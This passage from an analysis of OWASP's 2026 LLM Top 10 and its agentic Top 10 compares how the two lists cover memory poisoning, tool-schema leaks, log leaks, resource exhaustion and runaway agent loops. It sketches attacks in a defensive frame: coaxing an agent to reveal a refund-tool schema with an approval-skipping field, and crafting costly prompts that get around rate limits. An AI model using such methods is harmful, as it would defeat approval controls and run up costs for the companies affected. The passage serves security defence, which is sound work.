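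Prompt Injection has also moved closer to the agentic list, because it now includes instructions that persist in memory, which ASI06 (Memory & Context Poisoning) covers. The practitioners in Lambros and Wilson's study ranked memory poisoning highly, but OWASP expanded existing entries rather than giving it its own, because it thought thin new categories would fragment the list. For the same reason, it put cross-modal attacks, in which instructions are hidden in images or sound, under Prompt Injection.

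In two entries, OWASP added material on agents that is not the subject of any agentic category. Hidden Context Exposure, for example, now includes the schemas of an agent's tools, which describe what each tool does and what input it accepts. Suppose the schema for a refund tool includes an optional field that skips a manager's approval. A customer who gets the agent to reveal the schema learns what to ask for. OWASP treats such a leak as making other attacks worse, with severity ranging from harmless to critical. The remedy, as with a leaked system prompt, is to enforce rules like the approval requirement in separate software.

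OWASP has widened Sensitive Information Disclosure to include leaks through logs and reasoning traces, so these need the same controls as the agent's answers. Logging is also the defence against T8, so a team has to remove or protect sensitive data in its logs while keeping enough detail to reconstruct an incident.

The LLM Top 10 still has no entry on how agents authenticate each other's messages, which ASI07 (Insecure Inter-Agent Communication) covers, or on rogue agents, which ASI10 covers. Steve Wilson's advice on Excessive Agency shows how closely the two lists agree on defences. In *The hardest AI security problems*, Constantin (2026) reports that Wilson recommends read-only tools, requests that carry only the user's own rights, and human approval for actions that are hard to undo. Read-only tools are a remedy for ASI02, limiting requests to the user's rights is a remedy for ASI03,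 and human approval is part of the principle of Least Agency.

### What the rise of Unbounded Consumption means for T4

The main justification for giving T4 (Resource Overload) no agentic category was that the LLM Top 10 already covers excessive consumption. The 2026 edition strengthens this argument by adapting the entry further to agents. The entry now emphasises that an attacker can trigger expensive computation while spending almost nothing, and it recommends spending caps and circuit breakers for agents.

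A limit on the number of requests isn't enough to prevent this. Suppose a service allows each user 100 requests an hour. If an ordinary question costs the company one cent, a user can cost it at most $1 an hour. But if a carefully written question makes the model reason at length and call several tools, it might cost 50 cents, and the same limit would allow $50 an hour. A spending cap would stop the attack at whatever amount the company chose.

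The rise also weakens one possible reason for leaving T4 out, since practitioners evidently consider resource exhaustion important enough for a list of ten risks to LLM applications in general. But the new rank doesn't show that OWASP should have given T4 a category in December 2025.

- **Votes, not incidents.** Mend.io attributes the rise to practitioners' votes, and CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* explains it by their experience with the cost of running models. This doesn't mean such incidents are rare, because a company with an unexpected bill has little reason to report it to a vulnerability database.
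- **A broader subject.** Unbounded Consumption includes attacks on plain chatbots and the theft of a model by copying its behaviour. A vote for the entry is therefore not a vote for T4.
- **Relative ranks.** An entry can climb because voters have become less worried about others. Unbounded Consumption overtook four entries, and the rank doesn't show how much of the change came from greater concern about cost.
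- **Later evidence.** People who voted for the 2026 edition could draw on experience that the agentic team did not have when it chose its categories.

The new cross-reference from Unbounded Consumption leads to the agentic list, which has no category for resource exhaustion, so readers have to decide for themselves whether a loop belongs under ASI02 or ASI08.

Pillar Security's *Runaway Agent / Reasoning Loop DoS* shows how this can produce inconsistent labels. It describes an agent that retries a call 10,000 times and a faulty setup in which agents keep starting more agents until they exhaust a quota. Pillar Security maps both to ASI08 and LLM10:2025, although it maps the theft of an agent's computing power to ASI02. The chain of new agents may fit ASI08, but by Snyk's test a retry loop within one agent doesn't, because the fault hasn't spread. Since Pillar Security includes the year in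 the LLM label, a reader can translate it to LLM06:2026.

### Numbering in OWASP's other 2026 documents

OWASP published some of its 2026 guidance before the renumbering and some after it. OWASP dates its crosswalk between the agentic Top 10 and AIUC-1, a set of requirements for AI agents, to 25 May, and version 2.01 of its *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance* to 1 June. The 2025 edition was still current then, so readers should use it to interpret any LLM numbers in either document unless the text specifies another edition. The renumbering matters less for the crosswalk, which mainly maps to the ASI categories, whose numbers haven't changed.

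It is less clear which edition of the LLM Top 10 OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2* uses. The guide came out on 10 November, three months after the new list, but work on it could have begun well before then. OWASP's description of the guide doesn't specify an edition, and the menu on the same web page still listed the 2025 edition as the latest. The description of OWASP's larger framework crosswalk, released on 1 September, doesn't specify one either. In both documents, the name next to a number is the safest way to tell which risk OWASP means.

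OWASP's incident reports need the most care because readers may compare them over time. OWASP used the 2025 list in its first-quarter round-up, according to Claw Times, and labelled the attack on Mexican government agencies LLM06 and LLM02. The old LLM06 is LLM03 in the new numbering, so an analyst who combined this report with later ones by number alone would count a data breach as a case of excessive consumption.

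OWASP doesn't appear to have replaced either agentic document. On 2 December 2026, its *Resources Library* still listed the December 2025 agentic Top 10 and no revised edition of it or of the threats guide. OWASP has scheduled an agentic security summit in London for 9 December, a year after it published the list, but its notice doesn't mention a new edition. If OWASP revises the agentic Top 10 and adopts the 2026 LLM numbers, it will have to change 14 links in the appendix even if the ten categories stay the same.
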